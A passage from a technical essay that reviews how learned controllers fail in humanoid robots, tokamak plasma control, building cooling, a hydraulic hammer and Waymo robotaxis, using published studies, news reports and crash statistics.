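Here k is the combined stiffness of both ankles, m is the robot's mass, g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 meters per second squared) and h is the height of the center of mass above the ankles. If m is 35 kilograms and h is 0.65 meters, which are rough guesses for the G1, the threshold is about 223 newton-meters per radian. The walking settings provided 80 for each ankle, or 160 in total. Shehata's final design used at least 150 for each ankle, or at least 300 in total, and the robot stood.

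| Ankles | Combined stiffness (newton-meters per radian) | What happens to a one-degree tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Limp | 0 | Doubles every 0.18 s; reaches 20 degrees in 0.8 s |
| Walking settings, held still | 160 | Doubles every 0.34 s; reaches 20 degrees in 1.4 s |
| Final design | 300 | The robot returns toward upright |

(These figures treat the robot as a rigid body that pivots at the ankles, and ignore damping, which would slow the fall.)

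The softer ankles are not stiff enough to support the robot on their own, but it can walk with them because its walking controller keeps changing their target positions. A balancing robot needs a steady stream of roughly correct commands because a tilt can grow several times over in half a second.

In another attempt at the same switch, the controller began a two-second movement of the joints from the pose in which it had caught the robot to its own starting pose. As the ankles moved, they tipped the whole body forward. After 1.9 seconds the tilt reached 20 degrees, and a runtime monitor that Shehata had installed stopped the attempt. Most people would need longer than that to understand what was happening and reach for a button.

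A robot that is standing still has the most time to respond to a failure. In Shehata's final design, the motors had no torque for 45 to 140 milliseconds during the switch, and the robot's knees sagged by only 3 to 5 degrees. A robot with a damaged leg has far less time. *First do not fall* (2022), a study of a 100-kilogram humanoid, notes that a single joint failure often causes a fall and that the robot then has only a few milliseconds to decide what to do. In the study, the robot puts a hand on a wall, which prevents many of the falls but requires a wall within reach.

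### How often a fall breaks the robot

Published results range from almost no damage in dozens of falls to serious damage in one or two. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) describes a 16-kilogram robot without arms, built to survive learning experiments. It fell 38 times, including on concrete, and had two hardware failures, which the paper attributes to loose screws and glue. After most falls, the operator had it running again within three to five seconds. The much smaller robot in *ToddlerBot* survived up to seven falls before breaking, and a repair took 21 minutes of 3D printing and 14 minutes of assembly.

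Larger robots seem to do worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, made a life-size, 42-kilogram humanoid fall by cutting its power, tripping it or making it slip. After one or two dynamic falls, such as a sideways slip, the unprotected robot had severe failures, including cracked housings, damaged circuit boards and jammed or broken motors. They then padded its vulnerable areas with a material that stays soft in normal use and stiffens on impact, and the robot fell more than thirty times in a row without visible damage.

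Geometry explains part of the difference. A robot twice as tall as another of the same design weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with sixteen times the energy but has only eight times as much material to absorb it. But construction matters too, since the 16-kilogram robot withstood far more falls than the 3.5-kilogram one, which has 3D-printed parts.

Falls tend to damage the same parts of a robot. *Rhoban Football Club* (2019), by a robot soccer team, reports that the team's small humanoids could fall up to 20 times in a game, which regularly broke a motor in the neck. Software changes weren't enough to solve the problem, so the team fitted arcs of thick piano wire to the front and back of the robots. Far fewer neck motors broke after that, but shoulder motors kept breaking. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) reports that most of the damage in earlier experiments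 with a two-legged robot was to the head, followed by the shoulders and elbows, so its developers trained a policy to fall in a way that protects those parts. Learning how to land may therefore reduce the damage from falls that can't be prevented.

None of these counts gives a damage rate for learned controllers in general, because developers are most willing to let a robot fall, and to count its falls, when it is designed to survive them. Other robots are rarely allowed to fall. In *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), for instance, the G1 stayed attached to a gantry for safety, so the trials can't show how much damage its falls would have caused.

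The manufacturer AgiBot warns developers in its *Risk Warning and Safety Precautions for Motion Control Development* that its humanoid may lose its balance, fall or make severe abnormal movements even if they strictly follow the recommended procedure, which includes testing the policy in a second simulator first. The warranty doesn't cover damage from debugging a custom policy or losing control of it. The warning is presumably meant partly to limit the company's liability, and it gives no figures. AgiBot also advises developers to hang the robot from a suspension frame, keep their distance and have a charged emergency stop button ready. The frame matters as much as the button because a standing robot falls over when it loses power.

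## Learned control of fusion plasmas and industrial plants

A standing robot falls about a second after it loses power. The plasma in a fusion device can escape control within milliseconds, while the cooling system of a large building can run on the same settings for minutes. Engineers have tested learned controllers on both plasmas and cooling systems. In most of these tests, conventional controllers, preset limits or human operators also protected the machine, so the learned controller alone doesn't account for the lack of damage.

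### Why a tokamak plasma needs constant control

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Researchers hope to use tokamaks to generate power by fusing hydrogen nuclei. The plasma carries a large electric current, and coils around the vessel control its position and shape. A plasma that is taller than it is wide retains heat better, so operators stretch it with coils above and below that attract it, but this makes its vertical position unstable. If the plasma drifts upward, the upper coils pull on it more strongly and the lower coils more weakly, so it drifts further. Currents in the metal vessel slow the drift but soon die away. Without control, the drift grows exponentially, like the tilt of a standing robot but much faster.

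A disruption is a sudden loss of the plasma, for instance because it has drifted into the wall. The plasma's heat lands on the inner surfaces of the vessel, and the collapse of its current puts strong forces on the structure and can create a beam of very fast electrons. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, warn that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the inner surfaces of ITER, the large international tokamak now under construction. Wang, So and colleagues (2024), in *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, write that one disruption could stop a pilot power plant for months if nothing softened it. Operators can soften a disruption by injecting a large amount of gas, but this also stresses the machine, so Wang and colleagues consider it a last resort.

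Disruptions are common on research devices. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that 95 of 251 discharges (single runs of the machine) on that Chinese device ended in a disruption. Vertical drift caused 77 percent of these disruptions. The discharges preceded the team's trials of learned control, so abrupt failure is also common with conventional controllers.

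### The first learned magnetic controllers

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes the first tokamak magnetic controller designed with reinforcement learning. The team tested it on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland with 19 control coils. Tokamaks usually need several separately tuned controllers and a program that estimates the plasma's shape. On TCV, one neural network replaced all of these, using 92 magnetic and electrical measurements to set the voltage of every coil 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller formed the plasma before the network took over.

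The simulator was generally accurate, but the researchers knew it represented some plasma states poorly. They steered training away from those states with a method they call learned-region avoidance. If a simulated plasma entered such a state or crossed an operating limit, the run stopped and the network received a large penalty. They also used rewards to deal with a fault in the real power supplies, which can get stuck at zero output when the current in a coil changes direction and the controller requests too little voltage. After training with a reward that discouraged currents near zero, the network raised the voltage at these moments and avoided the fault.

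Region avoidance works only for errors the engineers know about. To cover some of the remaining uncertainty, they also used domain randomization, varying the plasma's resistivity, pressure and current distribution.

On the real device, the network held a range of plasma shapes, usually to within 2 centimeters. Without control, a vertical displacement of the most stretched plasma would have doubled about every half a millisecond, or once every five commands. When the researchers rewarded the network only for holding the plasma's position and current, it made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability and made the plant safer.

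Degrave and colleagues mention no discharge that ended early, but they present a set of demonstrations and don't count every attempt. They warn that their training can't guarantee that the controller will avoid disruptions. For a tokamak that can't tolerate disruptions, they recommend adding a simpler fallback controller or an interlock, a device that blocks dangerous commands or shuts the machine down.

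### Better scores and a disruption

Some quantities in the 2022 experiments settled slightly off target. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, explain that the network saw only the latest measurements, so it couldn't accumulate an error over time as a PID controller does. They gave it a running average of the error in plasma current as an extra input. In simulation, this greatly reduced the lasting error in the current but made the shape errors slightly larger. They did not report a test of this fix on TCV.

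They did test a stricter reward for accurate shape on the real device. In simulation, the stricter reward reduced the average shape error from 0.35 to 0.18 centimeters. On TCV, the controller trained with it had an error of 0.86 centimeters, compared with 0.70 for the controller trained without it. As in the racing studies, the controller that did better in simulation did worse on the real machine, though each figure comes from a single discharge.

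The error in the worse discharge started small and grew gradually, but the plasma stayed under control throughout. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the training range, and that its effects on the coil currents built up.

In another discharge, the controller was forming a "snowflake", a plasma with two X-points, points where the plasma's boundary crosses itself. It brought them to the intended 6.7 centimeters apart, but the plasma began to oscillate vertically and the boundary switched back and forth between the two X-points. The oscillations grew, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover. Tracey and colleagues don't report when the oscillations became detectable, so the warning time is unknown.

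The disrupted discharge was more accurate than the 2022 experiment by the published measure, with an average X-point error of 1.74 centimeters compared with 3.66. The disruption doesn't affect this average because it covers only the period when the controller still had the plasma under control.

### Shape control on DIII-D

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested learned controllers on DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States. Many tests used a plasma current of a million amperes, over six times the highest current in TCV's basic demonstration. In each discharge, the conventional system first formed the plasma and brought it close to the target shape. The learned controllers then took over partway through and ran during the last part of the discharge, to avoid interfering with other teams' experiments.

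DIII-D normally runs two control loops. One adjusts the plasma's shape 4,000 times a second with 18 coils, and the other corrects its height 20,000 times a second. The learned controller replaced the shape loop, and in the first test the researchers kept the vertical loop running. In the next discharge, they let the learned controller run for 3 seconds, three times as long as any training run, and switched off the vertical loop partway through. Control was equally accurate until the discharge ended. This is good evidence that the learned controller could stabilize the plasma without the vertical loop, at least in that discharge.

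In the same discharge, the heating was stronger than in the training case. The network kept the plasma's center on target, but the outer edge moved markedly closer to the wall, which an operator watching only the center would have missed. The higher pressure had expanded the plasma, and the network was also supplying 15 percent less total coil current.

The first controllers' errors in shape and center position stayed below 2 centimeters at low pressure and generally grew as the pressure rose. The simulated plasmas used in training cooled during each run, so these controllers had trained mostly at low pressure. One controller had trained with only short 2-megawatt bursts of heating, but on the real device it controlled a plasma heated continuously at 7.5 megawatts. Its errors were larger than usual but disappeared after the operators switched the heating off, which makes this a case of graceful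 degradation.

Subbotin and colleagues then changed the training so that the simulated pressure stayed constant within each run but varied between runs. The later controllers held the overall shape within 1.5 centimeters and the center within 1 centimeter, and the errors did not grow with pressure over the range tested. Sudden changes in heating and injections of fuel pellets had no visible effect on the position of the center or the X-point. The X-point's height was still typically off by about 4 centimeters.

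These gradual errors are surprising because the plasma is vertically unstable. Extra pressure probably mainly changes the shape in which the plasma settles, and reduces the loop's stability margin only slightly. Extra delay would reduce that margin directly, but Subbotin and colleagues didn't test it. Their results show that the controllers degrade gracefully under one kind of mismatch, but the same controllers could still fail abruptly under another.

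For future power plants, Subbotin and colleagues suggest defining normal operation as the range of plasma conditions covered in training. The plant would treat anything outside that range as a failure and activate machine protection. This rule is cautious, but it could have stopped the discharge with 7.5 megawatts of heating, in which the controller was less accurate yet still in control. If the protective response stresses the machine, frequent false alarms could harm it.

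The rule would also need a way to detect when the plasma has left the trained range. The simulated conditions varied in temperature and pressure profiles, which Subbotin and colleagues note are rarely available in real time. Their network receives only magnetic and electrical measurements. A plant could therefore leave the trained range without the network or its protection system detecting it.

### Avoiding tearing instabilities

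Seo and colleagues used learning on DIII-D for a different purpose. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect, which lets heat escape. It is the leading cause of disruptions. The researchers first trained a neural network on past experiments to estimate the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. They then used this network as the simulator in which to train a controller, with the following reward:

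reward = β if T < k, and k − T otherwise

Here β is the normalized plasma pressure, T is the predicted likelihood of tearing (from 0 to 1), and k is a threshold that the researchers chose. The controller's reward increases with pressure as long as T stays below k.

The learned controller set the total power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape. DIII-D's conventional control system turned these settings into commands for individual beams and coils, within preset limits. The researchers deliberately ran the experiments in conditions that make tearing likely.

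| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Conventional, with a fixed pressure target | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| Learned, k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, followed by a disruption |
| Learned, k = 0.5 | Lasted to the planned end of the high-current phase |
| Learned, k = 0.7 | Lasted to the planned end, with a high predicted likelihood of tearing |
| Learned, with additional radio-frequency heating | Lost control of the plasma current at 3.1 s and later disrupted |

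In the disruption at k = 0.2, a preset limit kept the cautious controller from responding to an instability that was detectable in advance. The controller had kept the beam power low for most of the discharge. About 300 milliseconds before the disruption, the prediction model could detect the coming instability, and the controller tried to reduce the power further. But the beams were already at the minimum power, which operators had set to keep the plasma from dropping into a less efficient state. The training had not included this limit.

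Seo and colleagues say that the loss of plasma current in the last discharge in the table was unintentional and not directly related to the learned controller. The predicted likelihood of tearing briefly rose above the threshold, and the controller brought it back down, but the plasma eventually disrupted because its current was too low. The controller apparently worked well, and the failure was in another part of the system.

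Before the team turned on learned control, all but one of the discharges in the session had disrupted. Afterward, only two did. That is encouraging, but the discharges under learned control came later in the session. The table also has only one of them for each threshold, so we can't conclude that a threshold of 0.7 is safer than one of 0.2.

A later analysis of the conventional discharge found that the model could have predicted the tearing 200 milliseconds before it happened. A program could adjust the beams in that time, but a person probably couldn't, since even an expert drone pilot takes slightly longer than that just to react.

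### More recent tests and larger machines

Xing and colleagues have since used a learned controller for the plasma's vertical position in more than ten real discharges on EXL-50U, and it kept the plasma stable each time. In the seven discharges described in detail, the average error was typically 1 to 5 millimeters, about the same as with PID control, and the learned controller used less coil effort. But it ran only within preset time windows, one of which lasted 200 milliseconds, and the conventional system controlled the plasma before and after. A window of that length is long enough to show that a controller can stop a drift that grows in milliseconds, but it would be too short to reveal a slow decline like the one on TCV.

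Conventional controllers can also have a lasting error. In the team's simulations, a linear-quadratic controller designed for one discharge settled at the wrong height when tested on another. Adding the accumulated error to its inputs solved the problem, and a similar change made the learned controller more accurate.

Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, tested a harder task in simulation. Their controller had to increase the current in a small starting plasma, enlarge it and form two X-points on EAST, a Chinese tokamak. A conventional controller still handled vertical stability. They ran 1,024 scenarios with different targets:

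| Target current (simulation) | Formed the required shape | Kept it to the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 100% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 98% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 59% | 28% |

The success rate stayed level across the first two ranges and then fell steeply. Adishchev and colleagues believe that no controller could reach many of the high-current targets without external heating. If so, the steep drop comes from a limit of the plant, like the edge of a robot's recoverable region, and better training wouldn't remove it.

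Wang and colleagues are more cautious about machines in which a disruption would be very expensive. They trained a policy to shut down the plasma in SPARC, a planned tokamak with a current of 8.7 million amperes, and tested it only in simulators. They consider it undesirable to give such a policy direct control without extensive validation and a history of operation on existing devices. Instead, they would use it to generate a library of shutdown plans, which engineers could check in a more detailed simulator before programming any into the machine. If other teams do the same, the operating record of learned control will come mostly from devices that can survive its failures.

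### Cooling buildings and running a chemical plant

A building's cooling system tolerates control errors much better than a plasma does. Its chillers cool water, which circulates through the building and absorbs heat from the air. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a learned controller at a university and at a site with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller recommended which equipment to run and what target temperatures and other settings to use. Conventional control loops in the equipment then made the fast adjustments needed to reach those settings.

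The controller learned from the building's own records, without a simulator. It therefore had no sim-to-real gap in the strict sense, but its predictions could still be wrong if the weather or the equipment changed. Several neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits. At each step, the program considered 100,000 possible combinations of settings and kept only those that met the condition

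μ + α·σ ≤ u

for each limited quantity. Here μ is the average prediction, σ measures how much the networks disagree, u is the limit and α sets how cautious the program is. Greater disagreement makes the program reject more options. It usually chose the remaining option with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for disagreement, and it occasionally tried a less certain option in order to learn.

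Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this method keeps the building within its limits only if the predictions are correct. They made manual adjustments where necessary. The building management system also checked every recommendation for safety, could change it before it reached the equipment, and could switch back to the old controller. The learned controller cut energy use by about 9 percent at the university and 13 percent at the other site while staying within the limits. These results show that the controller was safe with these safeguards in place, but not how many unsafe commands it would have sent without them.

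If such a controller gradually became less efficient, people might not notice. Tenants complain when a building is too warm, but nobody feels a 9 percent increase in the chillers' energy use, and hot weather or a busy week can easily hide it. Luo and colleagues therefore alternated daily between the learned controller and the old one, so that both faced similar conditions.

A small, gradual loss of efficiency would do almost no harm, but it would take a long time to detect, even if the old and new controllers ran on alternating days. Suppose that daily energy use still varies by 15 percent after adjusting for the weather. For a 9 percent difference between the controllers to be twice its standard error, each would have to run for about 22 days. A 3 percent difference would require 200 days each. Once the owner stops using the old controller, this comparison is no longer possible.

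*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these trials as two field experiments, not as evidence of broad, lasting use. The survey also doesn't count the cooling of Google's data centers as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public evidence doesn't rule out predictive control, a different method. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centers, so the disagreement may be partly about what to call the method.

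In March 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR announced that a controller trained with reinforcement learning had run a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. Operators had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't handle the task. The trial lasted much longer than any of the fusion experiments, and it shows that a learned controller can do useful work in a real plant. However, chemical plants have their own alarms, shutdown systems and operators, so 35 days of stable operation can't show how the controller would fail without them.

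### A hydraulic hammer without its safety software

Mines use large hydraulic hammers to break rocks that are too big to fall through a steel grate. In *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints*, Leiva, Canales and colleagues (2026) used a small excavator with a hammer on its arm as a stand-in for these machines. Its joints accept only three commands (extend, retract or stop) and can take up to about a second to respond. The researchers trained a model of the arm on about 68 minutes of data from a human operator, then used the model as a simulator to train policies that move the hammer to a target.

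They tested three learned policies and a planner, which used the same kind of model to search for good commands at each step. The tests ran in two simulators with the same model of the arm, but the second added realistic communication delays. A trial counted as a success if the hammer came within the tolerance at least once, at nearly the right angle.

| Controller | Within 2 cm, training simulator | Within 2 cm, simulator with delays | Within 2 cm, real machine | Within 12 cm, simulator with delays | Within 12 cm, real machine |
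|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best learned policy | 98% | 8% | 2% | 100% | 99% |
| Second learned policy | 99% | 4% | 1% | 94% | 43% |
| Third learned policy | 92% | 13% | 0% | 87% | 69% |
| Planner | 81% | 77% | 8% | 98% | 71% |

(The figures for the training simulator come from 500 trials and the others from 100.)

Nearly all of the best policy's loss was at the tight tolerance. Most of it had already appeared in the second simulator, so communication delay was probably the main cause, and engineers could have found the problem before using the real machine. The loss also mattered little for breaking rocks, since the hammer's chisel is 4 centimeters wide and Leiva and colleagues consider an error of up to 12 centimeters acceptable. The other controllers did much worse on the real machine even at 12 centimeters.

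The planner's results show why a simulated test can mislead. Delay hardly affected the planner in the second simulator, perhaps because it tended to swing around the target, which gave it many chances to come within 2 centimeters. On the real machine, its success rate at that tolerance fell from 77 to 8 percent. The most damaging mismatch was apparently in the arm model, which both simulators shared.

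Leiva and colleagues switched off their safety software for these trials to see what the controllers would do without it. Normally, one program stops the arm if it starts to oscillate or leaves its permitted workspace, and another stops it if commands arrive late or the arm might hit itself. With both programs off, the arm left the workspace in 7 percent of trials under the best policy and in 20 percent under the planner.

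A common failure of the planner and the third policy was that the arm stopped moving. Sometimes they sent only stop commands, and at other times they switched a command back and forth too quickly for the slow hydraulics to respond. Unlike on a drone, this rapid switching left the machine where it was. An operator could easily see that the arm had stopped, although in a mine one person may be responsible for several hammers and watch them through cameras.

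The trials took place in a workspace without obstacles. The controllers have no camera or other way to detect a loader, a rock or the grate, so even an accurate movement could cause a collision in a mine.

### Separating the controller from its protection

These tests differ in how much of the machine's safety came from something other than the learned controller, and in whether the researchers ever removed that protection:

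| Test | Other protection or control | Removed during a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic control on TCV | Conventional controller formed the plasma | No |
| Shape control on DIII-D | Fast vertical loop | Yes, in one discharge described in detail |
| Tearing avoidance on DIII-D | Conventional control of beams and coils, with preset limits | No |
| Vertical control on EXL-50U | Conventional control outside preset windows | No |
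| Building cooling | Safety checks on every command; old controller available | No |
| Hydraulic hammer | Software that stops the arm | Yes, in all comparison trials |

Removing the protection is the most direct way to measure what it contributes, but this is sensible only where a failure would cost little. For an expensive plant, engineers can instead count how often the protection intervenes. Suppose one controller never fails, another fails abruptly in one run out of ten, and an interlock catches 99 percent of those failures. Over 100 runs, the second controller has a 90 percent chance of causing no damage, so its accident record would probably look as good as the first one's. But the interlock would intervene about ten times for the second controller and never for the first.

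## Accidents in public and in commercial service

Humanoid robots now perform at trade shows, and driverless cars carry paying passengers on public roads. When one of these machines fails, outsiders usually get a video or a short company statement, but seldom the logs an engineer would need to find the cause.

### Humanoids on stage

A 4NE1 humanoid, built by Neura Robotics with a computer supplied by Qualcomm, fell over at Computex 2026, a computer trade show in Taipei. TechSpot's *Qualcomm's humanoid robot demo went hilariously wrong* (2026) describes how the robot, which is five feet nine inches tall, walked on stage, stood still beside a Qualcomm executive while he talked, and then folded over backward. In a statement printed in Creative Bloq's *This video of an AI robot collapsing mid-presentation gets funnier every time*, Qualcomm blamed a "brief communication glitch" that triggered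 a fault and then a controlled shutdown.

If Qualcomm is right, a learned controller did not cause the fall, since the same shutdown would have brought down a robot with conventional balance software. The robot's electronics must have detected the fault to respond to it, but the people on stage had no useful warning.

Qualcomm also said that the robot performed a designed "safe-collapse" by lowering itself to its knees, whereas TechSpot described a backward fold. Kneeling could be a safe state for a humanoid, but falling backward next to a person is not. Recordings from the robot's joints could show which account is correct. The extent of the damage is also unclear, partly because the stagehands dropped the robot while carrying it out. In *Qualcomm-powered robot collapses spectacularly on stage during company's keynote*, Tyson (2026) calls the stagehands "prepared", so the organizers may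 have expected that a prototype could fall.

In October 2026, a Unitree H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at an event in Hangzhou. The cause is unclear. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) relies on footage from the event, and Unitree did not reply to the newspaper's questions. Researchers often train flips with reinforcement learning, so a learned controller may well have been running, but a weak joint or a slippery stage could have caused the same fall. An operator could have done little once the robot had left the ground.

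A robot can also hurt someone while its controller works properly. In June 2026, a humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". If so, the robot performed its kick correctly and the organizers had let a child stand within reach. A monitor that checked only the robot's balance and joint positions would not have detected a fault.

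One of the most widely shared accidents of 2026 is too poorly documented to use as evidence about controllers. In August, a video appeared to show a robot sprinting past the finish line during practice for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. In the video, the robot hits a padded wall, staggers backward and falls, and sparks fly from its hip. Landymore (2026) notes in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* that several camera angles exist but that Futurism could not confirm the video's authenticity. The article gives no cause and includes no statement from the maker. Even if the video is genuine, it can't show whether the controller failed to brake, the command to stop came too late, or the track was too short.

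In the other video, from Shaoxing in September, a humanoid kicks a remote control out of its operator's hand. The robot came from Unitree according to iefimerida's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026), but from the Chinese Academy of Sciences according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026). RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) cites unnamed developers who blame either faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. Nobody has published data supporting either explanation.

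### Waymo's crash record

The record of Waymo's taxis is much better documented. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. By Waymo's calculation, they also had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The counts include crashes that other road users caused.

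| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |

The last row is the most relevant to physical stability, because a car that skidded off the road or swerved back and forth until it hit a pole would count as a single-vehicle crash. The row excludes cars that lost control and hit another vehicle first, but two single-vehicle crashes in 271 million miles suggest that the cars very rarely become unstable.

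An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion from older data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers only crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would typically report to the police. It reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 85 percent fewer that involved only one vehicle. The estimate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. The crash rate was 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

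This record is strong evidence that a narrow AI system can control a dangerous machine safely for a long time, but weaker evidence about how a learned controller behaves under a mismatch. A car in city traffic tolerates control errors well because it doesn't fall over when the control stops, normally uses only part of its tires' grip, and can usually brake to a halt within seconds. A humanoid in the middle of a flip has none of these advantages. Waymo's project also dates from 2009 and has a long history of driving on real roads, unlike a robot policy fresh from a simulator. The crash rates measure the whole service, including its sensors, maps and conventional components, so they can't isolate the contribution of any learned part.

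Stopping can be unsafe, even for a car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in which a teenager opened the door and got out while the car was moving. The car braked hard, which was a sensible response to an open door, but it ran over his foot at four miles per hour and remained on it for more than eight minutes until emergency services lifted the vehicle. His foot wasn't broken.

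### Driving into closed freeway lanes

In June 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of its cars because some had driven past signs announcing a closed ramp and into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The problem continued, and on November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the order followed repeated entries into active work zones and a video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them.

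Waymo then stopped freeway rides throughout the country. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A further recall covered 4,488 cars. In its filing, Waymo reported 11 entries into closed freeway lanes and offered no final remedy (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

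The cars apparently steered, accelerated and braked as usual, but they drove where they should not have. Nothing in these accounts suggests that any of them became physically unstable. An engineer looking for oscillation, saturated actuators or growing tracking error would probably have found none, because a car can follow its planned path perfectly even when that path leads into a work zone. The failure was in recognizing the closure or in deciding how to respond.

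The terms "gradual" and "abrupt" fit this failure poorly. To a road worker it was abrupt, because a car that had driven normally all day could appear among the cones within seconds. To the company and its regulator, it was a problem that recurred over months and left time to act, although the June recall did not solve it.

Even if none of the 11 entries caused a collision, that would be only weak evidence that they were safe for the people working in those lanes. If each entry had a 24 percent chance of causing a collision, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of the 11 would.

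The 82 percent reduction in injury crashes is compatible with all of this. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, not freeways. It also counts only crashes, so a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't affect the total. Such entries could become ten times as common without changing the statistics, until a car hit someone on a road that the comparison covers.

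### Why the records give no ratio of gradual to abrupt failures

China shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, 97 percent of the world total, according to an industry report cited in *China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications* (Liao, 2026). Nobody publishes how many hours these robots run or how often they fall. If a quarter of them worked one hour a day and fell once every 100 hours, they would fall about 100 times a day, and almost none of those falls would make the news. A few famous videos therefore can't establish the actual rate, which could be far higher or lower.

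Reporters and viewers also prefer abrupt failures to gradual ones. A robot that collapses beside an executive makes a more popular video than one that walks slightly worse each week until a technician replaces a motor. Accident reports leave out most failures that someone caught in time, and gradual failures are easier to catch. Reported accidents could therefore be mostly abrupt even if most failures were gradual.

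A video can also make a gradual failure look abrupt. A machine may move normally while its reserve of strength runs out, as with the drone whose controller compensates for a weakening motor. The camera records only the last second, when the reserve is gone. To classify the failure, an investigator would need the motor commands and temperatures from the minutes before.

Research papers have a different bias because developers choose which controllers to demonstrate and rarely describe the ones that never worked. The published accounts of Neuroflight, for example, don't explain how its many uncontrollable networks failed. Companies also choose what to show in their promotional videos. The day before the H2-X lost part of its leg, Unitree released a video of the robot doing a flip after jumping from a platform about four meters high. Global Times mentions both videos, but neither shows how many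 attempts succeeded or failed.

Papers may also overrepresent gradual failures relative to abrupt ones. A tracking error that grows with each added kilogram makes a good graph, while a robot that breaks on its second trial leaves little data and may end the experiment. Researchers also tend to stop a test when the machine starts to look unsafe, so the paper reports the decline but not the abrupt failure that might have followed.

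An invented example shows how far these preferences can distort the picture. A group of robots has 900 gradual failures and 100 abrupt ones:

| Source | Gradual failures reported | Abrupt failures reported | Share that are abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| News | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| Research papers | 90 | 2 | 2% |

The arithmetic behind the table is simple:

reported ratio = true ratio × (r_A / r_G)

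The reported ratio of abrupt to gradual failures equals the true ratio multiplied by r_A / r_G, where r_A is the fraction of abrupt failures that get reported and r_G is the same fraction for gradual ones. Recovering the true ratio therefore requires knowing r_A / r_G, which nobody has measured for either news or papers. A very different group of robots, with 100 gradual failures and 900 abrupt ones, would produce the same 11 news stories if reporters covered one in 100 of the gradual failures and one in 90 of the abrupt ones. Combining news with papers doesn't solve the problem, because their opposite biases cancel out only if they are equally strong.

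Compulsory reporting removes part of the bias. The US road-safety regulator requires companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles whether or not anyone filmed them, and the reports include many crashes that no journalist would cover. In 41 percent of the collisions that Waymo analyzed for severity, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. The requirement doesn't cover humanoid robots that fall on stage.

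Even for cars, the order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive. IIHS counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox in the 2021–2024 reports, but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. A company with a good record has more reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo's results may be better than its competitors'. A crash rate would also combine gradual and abrupt failures. Separating them would require a recording of how each machine behaved before it failed.

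## Whether a failure can be detected and stopped in time

An alarm can prevent damage only if

detection time + reaction time < warning time

Detection time is the delay between the first detectable sign of trouble and the alarm. Reaction time is the delay between the alarm and when a correction takes effect. Warning time ends when damage becomes unavoidable.

### How much time there is

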